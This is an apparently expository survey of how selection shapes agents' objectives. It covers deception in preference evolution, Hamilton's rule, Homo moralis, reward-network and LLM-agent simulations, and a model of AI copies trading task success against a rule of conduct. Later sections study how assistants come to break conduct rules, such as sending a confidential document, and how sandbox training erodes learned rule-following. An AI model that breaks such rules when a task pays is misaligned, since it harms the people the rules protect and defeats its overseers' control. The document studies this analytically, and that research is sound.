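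Many models assume that preferences are publicly observable. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) notes that this assumption is sometimes only implicit. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives agents perfect information about each other's altruism and names this as a limitation. Robson and Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, object that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", because the signals that reveal preferences also evolve.

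One reply is that faking may be expensive. Heifetz and colleagues studied a version of their duopoly in which firms signal their weights, and a false signal costs more the further it is from the truth. Lies can evolve along with the weights in this model, but the population still ends up with a nonzero weight.

Agents may also reveal their preferences through their actions. Suppose that the same volume-seeker and profit-seeker meet repeatedly, see only each other's past output, and always choose the best reply to the last round. The volume-seeker earns only 13.75 in the first round. In the second, its rival cuts output to 3.25 and the volume-seeker earns 17.9. By the third round, the volume-seeker's average profit is above 16, and outputs are moving towards 6 units for the volume-seeker and 3 for its rival. The profit-seeker responds this way without knowing its rival's objective. A mimic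 in this setting would have to keep producing 6 units to keep its rival at 3, so it would give up the extra profit that made faking attractive. This argument against faking fails when agents meet only once or twice, or when an agent can behave one way until the stakes are high and then change.

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each agent has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about the deceiver's next move. In all other matches, both agents see each other's preferences correctly.

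They found that even when deception has a low cost, stable populations in nearly all games with finitely many actions must play efficiently. Agents at the same level still recognise one another, so a secret handshake can undermine any inefficient population. But an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the *effective cost of deception*. This is the smallest ratio, across all higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of fooling an agent at the lowest level. The condition is also sufficient in games where an agent can always hold its opponent below the efficient payoff.

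As a rough illustration, suppose the duopoly's firms choose from a finite list of outputs. A firm that breaks the efficient agreement gains 20.25 − 18 = 2.25. If the only available increase in sophistication costs 0.5 and fools a rival in one match out of five, its effective cost is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which exceeds the gain, so honest cooperation is stable. If it fools a rival in one match out of four, the effective cost falls to 2, which is less than the gain, so deceivers can invade. Since no inefficient outcome is stable either, the population then has no stable state.

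This answers the mimicry objection better than assuming transparency does, but it keeps part of that assumption. In the main model, equally sophisticated agents never fool each other, and an agent is always as good at detecting lies as it is at lying. Whether ordinary mimicry would defeat the result depends on how far real agents depart from these two conditions.

### Rivals that refuse to respond

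An agent gains nothing from having a visible objective if its rival ignores it. If a profit-seeker always produced 4 units, a volume-seeker would produce 5.5 and earn 13.75, just as if its objective were hidden. The profit-seeker would earn 10, more than the 9 it would earn by cutting its output in response to the volume-seeker's objective.

DiGiovanni and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argue that most indirect evolutionary models leave out agents with a fixed action by assuming that everyone plays a best response. They added fixed-action agents to a class of games that includes the duopoly with spite, and found that neither a population of best responders nor one of fixed-action agents is uniquely stable. In a population of spiteful firms with a weight of −1/3, firms that always produce 4.5 units earn just as much, so selection cannot keep them out. If working out a best response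 reduces an agent's payoff even slightly more than repeating a fixed action does, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play the ordinary equilibrium action, which in this duopoly is 4 units.

They defend evolved preferences on the grounds that agents face many different situations. A fixed-action agent needs a separate rule for each game, while an agent with a single preference can work out what to do in all of them. In simulations with two games, populations of ten agents ended up with altruistic or spiteful preferences once each extra rule carried a large enough penalty. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.0015 was sufficient, which is less than 1 per cent of the payoff at either game's ordinary equilibrium. But it was 150 times the penalty for working out best responses, and the researchers concede that this ratio may look unrealistically large.

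DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the secret handshake, a strategy of imitating strangers and cooperating with one's own kind. This is more complicated than playing a fixed action, so if complexity is penalized, it cannot invade a population that always plays the ordinary equilibrium of a single game. They only conjecture that something similar holds across several games. The claim that selection leads to efficiency therefore depends on how heavily agents are penalized for treating different opponents differently.

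A commitment can also backfire if it doesn't make rivals behave better. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) analyses a "moral AI" that commits people in their dealings with others. Its commitment exposes conditional cooperators, who cooperate if others do, to exploitation by selfish people. Over a wide range of population mixtures, selfish people earn more in every equilibrium, and selection works against the preferences that made the AI valuable.

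DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their argument may also apply to reinforcement learning agents that train together. Training commonly penalises complicated policies, and neural networks may favour simple functions anyway, so these agents might develop altruistic or spiteful preferences that serve them across many tasks. This remains a conjecture, since the paper's simulations used simple games and no neural networks. The argument also requires agents to learn what the others want, and DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that agents often have reason to hide this.

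## Does selection favour selfish or cooperative objectives?

In the duopoly, a firm gained from an unusual objective mainly because its rival could see it. Ok and Vega-Redondo found that selection favours agents that aim directly at their own payoff when objectives are hidden and agents meet at random. But selection can still favour cooperative objectives that are hidden if agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance.

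The donation game is the simplest setting for this question. Two agents each decide whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. A selfish agent values only its own fitness, so it never helps. An altruist also gives some weight to its partner's fitness, and it helps if that weight is more than 1/3. Two such altruists gain 2 each, while two selfish agents gain nothing. When a selfish agent meets such an altruist, the selfish agent gains 3 and the altruist loses 1.

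### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If altruists make up a share p, the average payoffs are

- 3 × [r + (1 − r)p] − 1 for an altruist
- 3 × (1 − r)p for a selfish agent.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 3r − 1. The share p cancels out, so how well altruists do relative to selfish agents doesn't depend on how common altruists are. The table shows a population that is half altruists.

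| Assortment r | Altruist's average payoff | Selfish agent's average payoff | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | +0.5 |

At r = 0.2, selection removes the altruists, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0. At r = 0.5, it removes the selfish agents, and the average rises to 2. The threshold is r = 1/3, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. In general, helping spreads when

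r × benefit > cost

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, r is genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, selection would favour helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling.

An altruist does well on average only because its partners tend to share its objective, not because its help makes them help in return. Kinship can bring this about, but so can any other source of assortment, such as offspring settling near their parents.

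The altruist's objective also doesn't need to mention kin or type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* contrasts altruism aimed at relatives or reciprocators with a simpler concern for anyone nearby. If our ancestors rarely had the chance to waste help on outsiders, the simpler motive may have brought the same benefits with fewer resources. In the donation game with r = 0.5, a rare altruist that helps everyone gets an average payoff of 0.5, while one that recognises and helps only its own type gets 1. If recognition lowers the payoff by more than 0.5, helping everyone is better. Like other proxies, this motive could become harmful in new circumstances, and it would do so if strangers became common.

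### Homo moralis

Hamilton's rule gives the conditions under which helping spreads, whatever the helper's motive. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which motives spread. In their model, agents from a large population meet in pairs, and each knows its own preferences but not its partner's. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff of an agent that does x while its partner does y. An agent with *Homo moralis* preferences maximises

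u = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first term contains the agent's actual payoff, and the second contains the payoff it would get if its partner chose the same action. The weight κ, which Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality, runs from 0 to 1. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 ignores what its partner actually does and follows a version of Kant's principle of acting only in ways you would want everyone to act.

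Their main result is that, under some technical conditions, the stable degree of morality, κ, equals the degree of assortment, r. A population with these preferences resists any rare newcomer that behaves differently. If mutation can supply every kind of preference, a population that settles on other behaviour can be invaded.

A rare newcomer that does x meets another newcomer with probability r and otherwise meets a resident, which does y. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − r) × π(x, y) + r × π(x, x). Residents with κ = r maximise this same expression, so they already do whatever would earn a newcomer the most, and a newcomer that does anything else earns less.

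In the donation game, helping changes an agent's utility by 3κ − 1, so an agent with κ = r helps exactly when Hamilton's rule is satisfied. This game has only two actions, however, so agents with κ = 0.4 and κ = 0.9 behave identically and selection cannot separate them. A graded version can. Suppose that giving x units costs the giver x²/2 and brings the partner 3x. An agent with morality κ then gives 3κ units. If r = 0.5 and the residents have κ = 0.5, each resident gives 1.5 units and earns 3.375. Rare newcomers earn less:

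| Newcomer's κ | Units it gives | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 |

A newcomer with too much morality loses as much as one with too little. The residents would all be better off with κ = 1, since each would give 3 units and earn 4.5. But a newcomer with κ = 0.5 would earn 5.625 in that population, so κ = 1 wouldn't last.

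Without assortment, κ is 0 and selfishness is stable, as Ok and Vega-Redondo found. When r is above zero, selfishness is unstable in games where actions can be adjusted smoothly and each agent's payoff depends on what its partner does. It can survive when the choices are coarser. In a prisoner's dilemma that Alger and Weibull analyse, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets 2. Agents with κ = r always defect up to r = 1/4 and always cooperate from r = 2/3. Below 1/4, selfish agents behave the same way as agents with κ = r, so selection does not eliminate them.

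### Morality or ordinary altruism?

An ordinary altruist maximises its own payoff plus a weight times its partner's. In the graded game, an altruist with a weight of 0.5 gives 1.5 units, the same as *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) looked for games where the two motives lead to different behaviour.

In one example game, each of two agents receives four times the larger of their efforts, minus the square of its own effort. They do best when one works hard and the other rests, but they cannot agree on who does which, so they choose their efforts at random. With r = 0.5, *Homo moralis* agents spread their efforts evenly between 1 and 2 and earn 4.33 on average. A newcomer that chooses between efforts of 0.5 and 2.5 by coin toss earns 4.75, so it can invade. *Homo moralis* misses this strategy because it evaluates each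 effort as though its partner would make the same one, whereas two coin-tossers often make different efforts, so that only one of them works hard. Altruists with a weight of 0.5 spread their efforts between 0 and 3 and earn 5.

In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) returned to Alger and Weibull's claim that moral and altruistic preferences differ sharply. They conclude that, if agents may randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with a weight equal to the assortment. They also found a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem as originally stated, in which a newcomer earns 3.7512 while the residents earn 3.75. They consider this a relatively minor failure and repair the theorem by restricting which newcomers can appear.

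The dispute matters little for whether selection favours selfish or cooperative objectives, because on either account assortment determines how much weight an agent gives to something other than its own payoff. It is more doubtful whether assortment explains human morality. Akdeniz and colleagues call the cross-species evidence mixed at best. Humans don't interact with genetic relatives unusually often, and their morality extends to strangers. They are also unusually good at reading each other's preferences, which the theory assumes are hidden.

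### Rewards for other agents' apples

These models assume that agents already know how to act on their preferences. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested cooperative rewards in agents that have to learn. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, an agent earns a point for each apple it picks, but apples stop growing once waste fills a nearby aquifer. An agent has to stop picking apples to clean the aquifer, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so picking them too quickly ruins the supply.

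Each agent learned from its own points plus the output of a small neural network, called a reward network. This network took the recent points of all five players as input, so it could make another player's apples pleasant or unpleasant to the agent. Its weights evolved through population-based training, the method behind the Capture the Flag agents. Fitness depended only on points from the game. The researchers compared several arrangements:

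| Matching | Reward network | What determined its fitness | Group's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | None | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | A separate one for each agent | The agent's own points | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | – | Same as with random matching |
| Assortative | A separate one for each agent | The agent's own points | Very high |
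| Random | The same one for all five | The group's total points | About as high as with assortative matching |

With random matching and separate networks, selection disfavours a reward for other players' apples. An agent with this reward cleans while the other four eat, so they score more points and the program copies them instead. Assortative matching grouped agents that had recently cleaned a lot together. In Harvest, it grouped agents that had scored less than their group's average. Cooperative agents then benefited from each other's restraint, as altruists do in the donation game when r is high.

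Matching achieved nothing without a reward network. The program also copied policies, so an agent could inherit a habit of cleaning, but it would probably soon lose the habit if it were rewarded only for its own apples.

Another solution was to pick one reward network at random for each game and give it to all five players, so none of them could benefit from having a more selfish reward than the others. In terms of Hamilton's rule, assortment among reward networks was 1, although the program still matched policies at random and copied them according to their individual points.

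Wang and colleagues used a shared network and also judged it by the group's total. In the donation game, either change alone would be enough to favour altruists. If both partners always have the same objective, r is 1 and altruists gain 2. If partners have different objectives but each gets credit for the pair's total, an altruist's help still raises that total by 2. Testing a shared network with individual credit, or separate networks with group credit, would show which change the learners needed.

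The evolved networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, a simple reward for other players' success was apparently enough. In Harvest, the two output weights were large and had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex reward that may have kept other agents from taking too many apples.

The assumptions favour cooperation, since every agent knew exactly how many points the others had recently earned, and the matching program had an accurate measure of cooperation. The error bands show variation among agents in a population, not among repeated runs, so it is unclear how reliably further runs would produce cooperative networks.

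### When the designer selects for cooperation

Cooperative objectives survive more easily when cooperation is the criterion for selection. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, selected rewards for three goals in the game Pong. An agent controls the right-hand paddle and receives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, depending on whether the ball is behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own. The signal 110, for example, gives a reward of 1 in the first two positions and 0 in the last. There are eight such signals.

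The researchers trained a separate learner on each signal. After every million steps, they eliminated the worst signal for each goal and added new ones until they had tried all eight.

| Goal | Measure of fitness | Surviving signal | When the agent earns reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winning | Points scored | 100 | The ball is behind the opponent |
| Losing | Points lost | 000 | Never |
| Cooperation | Length of rallies | 110 | The ball is anywhere except behind the agent |

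Most designers would have written down only the signal for winning. An agent with signal 000 has nothing to learn from and loses nearly every point, so its survival was largely luck. When Muszyński and colleagues trained agents on all eight signals without eliminating any, the agents with five of the signals lost between 1,370 and 1,382 points in the test after eight million steps.

Signal 110, which survived selection for cooperation, also rewards scoring, and agents trained on it scored more points than those trained on any other signal except 100. Its main rival was 010, which rewards only keeping the ball in play. After eight million steps, rallies averaged 253 steps with 110 and 181 with 010, but a million steps later the averages were 223 and 229, so the choice between the two signals depended on when the search stopped.

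Unlike in Cleanup, cooperating here didn't reduce an agent's fitness, because agents with different signals never met and fitness was measured by rally length. The experiment shows that a designer can select a cooperative objective directly, but it doesn't test whether that objective would survive among selfish rivals.

### Users who copy successful neighbours

Language-model agents can undergo selection without any training on rewards. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who have AI assistants play repeated games for them. Each user has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. Before the simulation, the researchers asked each model to write strategies based on words such as "altruistic" or "self-interested" and turn them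 into short programs. These programs play the games without running a language model.

The games last 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, the group shares twice the units its players contribute. In the collective risk game, every player receives two units if at least half the group gives up one. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows from what they leave.

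After playing four games, each user picks another user at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is 50 per cent if the two have earned the same and rises with the other's lead, to at most 73 per cent. The model and the attitude each have a 0.25 per cent chance of mutating. Willis and colleagues ran each version 100 times for 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare on a scale from 0 per cent (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100 per cent (the highest).

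| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If payoffs had no influence on copying, the Collective share would average 50 per cent. Against that baseline, large groups selected strongly for Selfish users, which fits AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that selection tends to favour selfish AI. This pressure was mostly weaker in small groups, but the Collective attitude had a slight majority only in the common pool game.

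Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of Collective users, who do well together and attract imitators. However, if lucky groupings were the main cause, averaging over more games should have weakened the effect, but raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 changed little. Incentives also differ with group size. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Many of the programs also cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round, so one player's cooperation influences them much less when that player is one of 63 opponents than when it is one of three.

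Users inherit only a model and an attitude. When a user's model or attitude changes, the simulation draws a new program at random from the matching set, so a particularly successful program isn't copied. The attitude is an instruction rather than a trained reward, which would shape what an agent learns. A user can replace an instruction at once, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective programs cooperated in 39 per cent of the situations that Willis and colleagues tested, compared with 68 per cent for Claude's. In the common pool game, programs written for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective programs, whichever model wrote them.

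An inherited label such as Selfish or Collective can be a poor guide to the outcome. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to payoffs, the share of users choosing the Collective attitude in small common pool groups fell from 56 to 12 per cent, yet welfare rose from 91 to 94 per cent. At that sensitivity, 87 per cent of users chose Gemini with the Selfish attitude, and its Selfish programs harvested little enough to preserve the resource in small groups.

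Willis and colleagues present these results as the states that imitation tends towards, not as forecasts. They assume users care only about payoffs and can switch models for free. Brand loyalty or switching costs would at least slow the process.

### Which conditions favour which objectives

Repeated meetings can support cooperation without assortment. Suppose donation-game partners meet again with probability w after each round. A reciprocator helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Two reciprocators each earn 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds, while a selfish agent that never helps gets 3 from a reciprocator once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocators therefore resist such agents when 2/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3, which is the same threshold as for assortment.

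This favours cooperative *behaviour*, but not necessarily a cooperative objective. A selfish agent that understood its partner's rule would also help, because helping would increase its own reward. Learners can even cooperate against their own interests. In one of Mintz and Fu's public goods games, an agent gave up 1 for each contribution and got back only 0.9 from it, yet with some learning settings agents contributed 85 per cent of the time.

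A cooperative objective is an advantage in itself when an agent must help without expecting repayment and its partners are likely to share the objective. Even then, the outcome depends on which agents compete with each other to leave descendants. The threshold of r = 1/3 in the donation game assumes that each agent competes with the whole population. If instead only the higher earner in each pair leaves descendants, with ties settled by a coin toss, altruism declines even at r = 0.9, because an altruist always loses to a selfish partner and only ties with another altruist. If pairs compete with other pairs on total payoff, altruists have the advantage even with random matching.

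| What selection compares | When altruists spread |
| --- | --- |
| The two partners in each pair | Never |
| All agents in the population | When r is above 1/3 |
| The total payoffs of pairs | At any r |

Competition between partners can favour spite, which is worse than selfishness. An agent that gives up 1 unit of reward to make its partner lose 3 finishes 2 units ahead of it, so a tournament that ranks partners against each other would select for agents that do this.

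## Which objectives last when every copy faces the same risk?

The calculations so far have compared types by their average number of copies, which works when good and bad luck even out across a large population, but not when every copy in a lineage has the same luck at once. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, compare an action that yields 2 or 4 offspring with equal probability to one that always yields 3. Both average 3 offspring, but if all members of a lineage get the same result in each generation, one good and one bad generation multiply its size by 8, while two generations of the safe action multiply it by 9.

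A *common risk* is one that turns out the same way for every copy at once. Under common risk, a lineage's long-run size depends on its *growth rate*, the expected logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies in a generation. This is because taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, and over many generations the average term in that sum approaches its expected value.

### One state for every copy

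In Brennan and Lo's model, each individual lives for one generation and chooses once between two actions, *a* and *b*. It chooses *a* with probability *f*, and its offspring inherit *f*. In their opening example, in 60 per cent of generations *a* yields 3 offspring and *b* yields none, and in the other 40 per cent the reverse happens. A lineage that always chooses *a* dies out the first time conditions favour *b*. The lineage that grows fastest chooses *a* 60 per cent of the time.

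Psychologists call this pattern *probability matching*, and researchers have observed it in ants, fish, pigeons and people. When people guess how a biased coin will land, they tend to guess heads about as often as heads comes up, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more likely side. Brennan and Lo suggest that selection under common risk produced this behavior. Their explanation applies even to organisms that don't understand the risk or have no nervous system.

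In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the model to agents whose two objectives, completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, can conflict. For example, an assistant that receives a request for a confidential document can send it (the task action) or withhold it (the conduct action). Every copy in the lineage faces the same state, which determines which action lets a copy reproduce. Each copy that took that action leaves m copies, and the others leave none. The inherited trait f is now the probability of taking the task action. In a very large lineage, f is also the share of copies that take it.

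The lineage multiplies by m × f in a task state and by m × (1 − f) in a conduct state. If task states have probability p, its growth rate is

log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

The slope of this expression, p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero at f = p, so the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as that action pays off.

Suppose p = 0.8 and m = 2. Ten typical generations contain eight task states and two conduct states, in any order. A lineage that starts at size 1 fares as follows.

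| Share taking the task action | Chance that a copy earns the reward | Growth factor in a task state | Growth factor in a conduct state | Size after ten typical generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A copy in the 80/20 lineage earns the reward less often than a copy that always chooses the task, but the 80/20 lineage ends up the largest.

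Average sizes give a different ranking. After ten generations, an all-task lineage has an 11 per cent chance of having grown 1,024-fold and an 89 per cent chance of having died out, so its average growth is 110-fold, compared with only 22-fold for the 80/20 lineage. If fitness means the expected number of copies, the all-task lineage is therefore fitter, and remains so even as its chance of survival falls towards zero.

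Two lineages, one that pursues only the task and one that follows only the rule, wouldn't protect the population either. The first conduct state would eliminate the task lineage, and the first task state would eliminate the rule lineage. The variation has to exist within a lineage, among copies that inherit the same policy.

An agent that maximises its own expected reward always takes the task action here. An agent that weighs both objectives and picks the action with the higher score also repeats its choice whenever it meets the same situation. Brennan and colleagues prove that any lineage whose members behave this way eventually dies out if there is a situation in which both actions sometimes succeed. A second objective helps only if the copies also split between the two actions.

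### What the wrong split costs

*Growth regret* is the growth rate that a lineage gives up by not matching. Subtracting its growth rate from the best one gives

p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which statisticians know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With p = 0.8, an 85/15 split has a regret of 0.009, so after ten generations the lineage is about 91 per cent as large as one that matches. A 90/10 split has a regret of 0.044 and ends up at 64 per cent. For 95/5, the regret is 0.14 and the lineage is about a quarter as large. Small errors are cheap, and the cost roughly quadruples when the error doubles, until it becomes infinite at 100/0.

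### When matching stops paying

This result depends on all copies sharing the same risk. Suppose instead that each copy serves a different user, who decides independently whether to reward the task. A very large lineage then multiplies by nearly the same factor in every generation, m × [0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)]. With m = 2, this is 1.6 if all copies choose the task and 1.36 if they split 80/20. The best choice for one copy is again the best for its lineage, and Brennan and Lo prove that this holds generally when risks are independent. The lineage also grows faster than under common risk, where the best split multiplies it by about 1.21 per generation.

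When risk is partly common and partly independent, the best share for the task action changes gradually. Brennan and colleagues calculate that it is 88 per cent if all copies share the same state in half of the generations, and 97 per cent if they share it in one generation out of ten. A model that serves many customers on one platform presumably faces some common risk, because the platform can change its rules for every copy, and some independent risk, because each customer judges their own copy.

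The result also depends on failure leaving no copies. If a copy that breaks the rule in a conduct state still leaves a tenth of the usual number of copies, the best share of task actions rises from 80 to 89 per cent. If it leaves a fifth, the best policy is to take the task action every time. Brennan and Lo give a general test for two actions, a and b. A mixture grows fastest only if the ratio of a's offspring to b's, averaged over the states, exceeds 1, and the average of b's offspring divided by a's does too. When a violation leaves a fifth of the usual copies, the average for conduct over task is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so hedging is no longer worthwhile.

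Small lineages have a further problem, because an 80 per cent chance of choosing the task does not guarantee that 80 per cent of the copies will choose it. If ten copies each choose independently, there is an 11 per cent chance that they all choose the task, and a conduct state would then wipe them out. The formulas assume a lineage too large for this to happen.

### Three ways to resolve the conflict

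A designer rarely knows p in advance, and p differs between situations. People may usually want an assistant to share a lunch menu but never medical records. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for handling this.

The *task-only policy* always takes the task action. If conduct states have an overall probability of 10 per cent, its lineage lasts ten generations on average.

The *fixed linear policy* weighs the stakes. Write u_T for how much the task matters in a situation and u_C for how much the rule matters. The policy takes the task action with probability

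1 / (1 + exp(θ_C × u_C − θ_T × u_T))

where the designer chooses the weights θ_T and θ_C once and for all. Its copies always divide between the two actions, so a conduct state never eliminates all of a very large lineage. But if θ_T is above zero, a sufficiently valuable task outweighs any rule. Setting θ_T to zero removes this weakness at the cost of making the policy take the task action at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it.

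The *learned policy* keeps a count for each situation. If it starts with no preference between actions, then after n encounters, k of which rewarded the task, it takes the task action with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). For example, if eight of ten encounters rewarded the task, the probability is 9/12, or 75 per cent. The formula doesn't include the size of the stakes, so making the task more valuable can't by itself get this policy to break a rule. Brennan and colleagues call the process *socialisation* when the rewards reflect human judgements.

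Selection can produce the same formula without any learning. Suppose a population contains many lineages whose fixed values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After eight task states and two conduct states, the lineages that best fitted those states have grown the most, and the population's average share is also 75 per cent. In this model, the inner loop of learning and the outer loop of selection lead to the same average behaviour.

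Brennan and colleagues compared the policies in 144 equally likely situations, with both kinds of stakes ranging from 0.25 to 3. In 84 of them, people reward the task more often when it matters more than the rule. In the other 60, where u_C is 2 or higher, they never reward the task. The task-only lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. The best fixed weights have a regret of 0.074 per generation. With these weights and u_C at 2.5, the formula gives a 29 per cent chance of breaking the rule when u_T is 3 and above 99 per cent when u_T is 6. The learned policy's regret falls to 0.005 after 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation.

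The learned policy takes about 1,260 generations to overtake the fixed one. In one simulated run, after 20,000 generations, it still broke the rule more often than the fixed policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task. The environment also favors the learner, because no pair of fixed weights can reproduce its sudden boundary at u_C = 2. Without that boundary, a designer who knew the right weights could have matched people's judgements from the first generation, while the learner would still have needed time to discover them.

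### From a test environment to one with rules

Agents often develop in a sandbox, a closed test environment where an automated scorer may check only whether the task was completed. Every state there is a task state, so p = 1, and a lineage grows faster when it assigns more of its copies to the task. With m = 2, an all-task lineage doubles each generation, while an 80/20 lineage multiplies by 1.6. If they start at the same size, the 80/20 lineage is 11 per cent as large as the all-task lineage after ten generations and about 1/70,000 as large after 50. Selection in the sandbox removes the copies that would have protected the lineage elsewhere, much as root-seekers crowded out offspring-seekers before the blight.

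Once the all-task lineage enters an environment that also rewards conduct, the first common conduct state eliminates it. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of a conduct state, the lineage has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 generations, and it earns the reward in every generation it survives. Neither a high score in the sandbox nor a good early record outside it shows that such a lineage will last.

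### How later training erodes learned conduct

A learned policy can also move in the other direction, from people to a sandbox. Suppose it has met a situation 100 times among people, who rewarded conduct every time, and then meets the same situation in a sandbox that rewards the task. After n encounters there, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + n)/(102 + n). This reaches one half when n = 100, so undoing the habit takes as much contrary experience as it took to form it.

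The first violation comes much sooner. The table shows when an evaluator who checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter becomes more likely than not to have seen a violation.

| Memory | Encounters among people | Sandbox encounters until most copies break the rule | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
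| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Favours recent events | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Favours recent events | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

The chance of a violation at each encounter starts near zero and rises steadily, so the accumulated risk grows with the square of the number of encounters. A hundred times as much experience among people therefore delays the first violation only about tenfold. Deploying more copies shortens that delay. If 100 copies act at every encounter, the formula implies that even after 1,000 encounters among people, at least one copy will more likely than not commit a violation within four sandbox encounters.

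The last two rows describe a learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time. No amount of earlier experience can protect it for more than seven encounters. But it adapts faster when people change their minds, so neither kind of memory is always better.

### When a built-in prohibition does better

A learned policy never completely stops breaking a rule, because its formula always gives the task action some probability. A designer can instead start the policy with a strong bias against the task action, as if it had already seen 10,000 conduct states, or remove that action. Brennan and colleagues calculate what happens over 139 encounters with one situation, both if the designer is right that people never reward the task there and if people actually reward it 5 per cent of the time.

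| Starting point | Designer right: expected violations, one copy checked each time | Designer right: chance that 100 copies never violate | Designer wrong: chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leaning | 4.5 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| Leaning worth 10,000 conduct states | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

If the designer is right, the prohibition does best, and its advantage matters most when a single violation can end the whole deployment, for instance because a regulator halts it. If the designer is wrong, the prohibition is fatal at the first task state, which comes after 20 encounters on average. The strong leaning hardly helps in that case. In theory, it lets a very large lineage survive because a few copies still take the task action, but in a deployment of 100 copies, usually none does.

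These figures again assume that a copy that fails leaves no descendants. If copies that refuse a rewarded task instead leave half the usual number, and violators leave none, the best policy is to always refuse unless people reward the task in more than half of cases. A learner that knew this could keep a strict rule while its evidence supported it, and abandon the rule if the evidence changed. Its resistance to a sandbox would also grow in proportion to its earlier experience, rather than to the square root of that experience.

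### Small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues then tested whether networks trained in the ordinary way behave like the counting rule. Each network received the two stakes as inputs and returned a probability of taking the task action. Some networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded. Others used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an agent's own rewarded actions more likely. Networks of both kinds learned either from only the newest observation or from their whole history, which is called replay. Training lasted 20,000 generations in the environment with 144 situations, then 3,000 in a sandbox, with five random seeds.

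| Network | Growth regret before the sandbox | Rule-breaking in the sandbox, where people never reward the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts rewards, with replay | 0.001 | 12% after 21 encounters per situation |
| Predicts rewards, no replay | 0.13 | Over 97% after 3.5 encounters |
| REINFORCE, with replay | 1.1 and rising | Almost none after 21 encounters |
| REINFORCE, no replay | 1.3 | 100% after 10 encounters |

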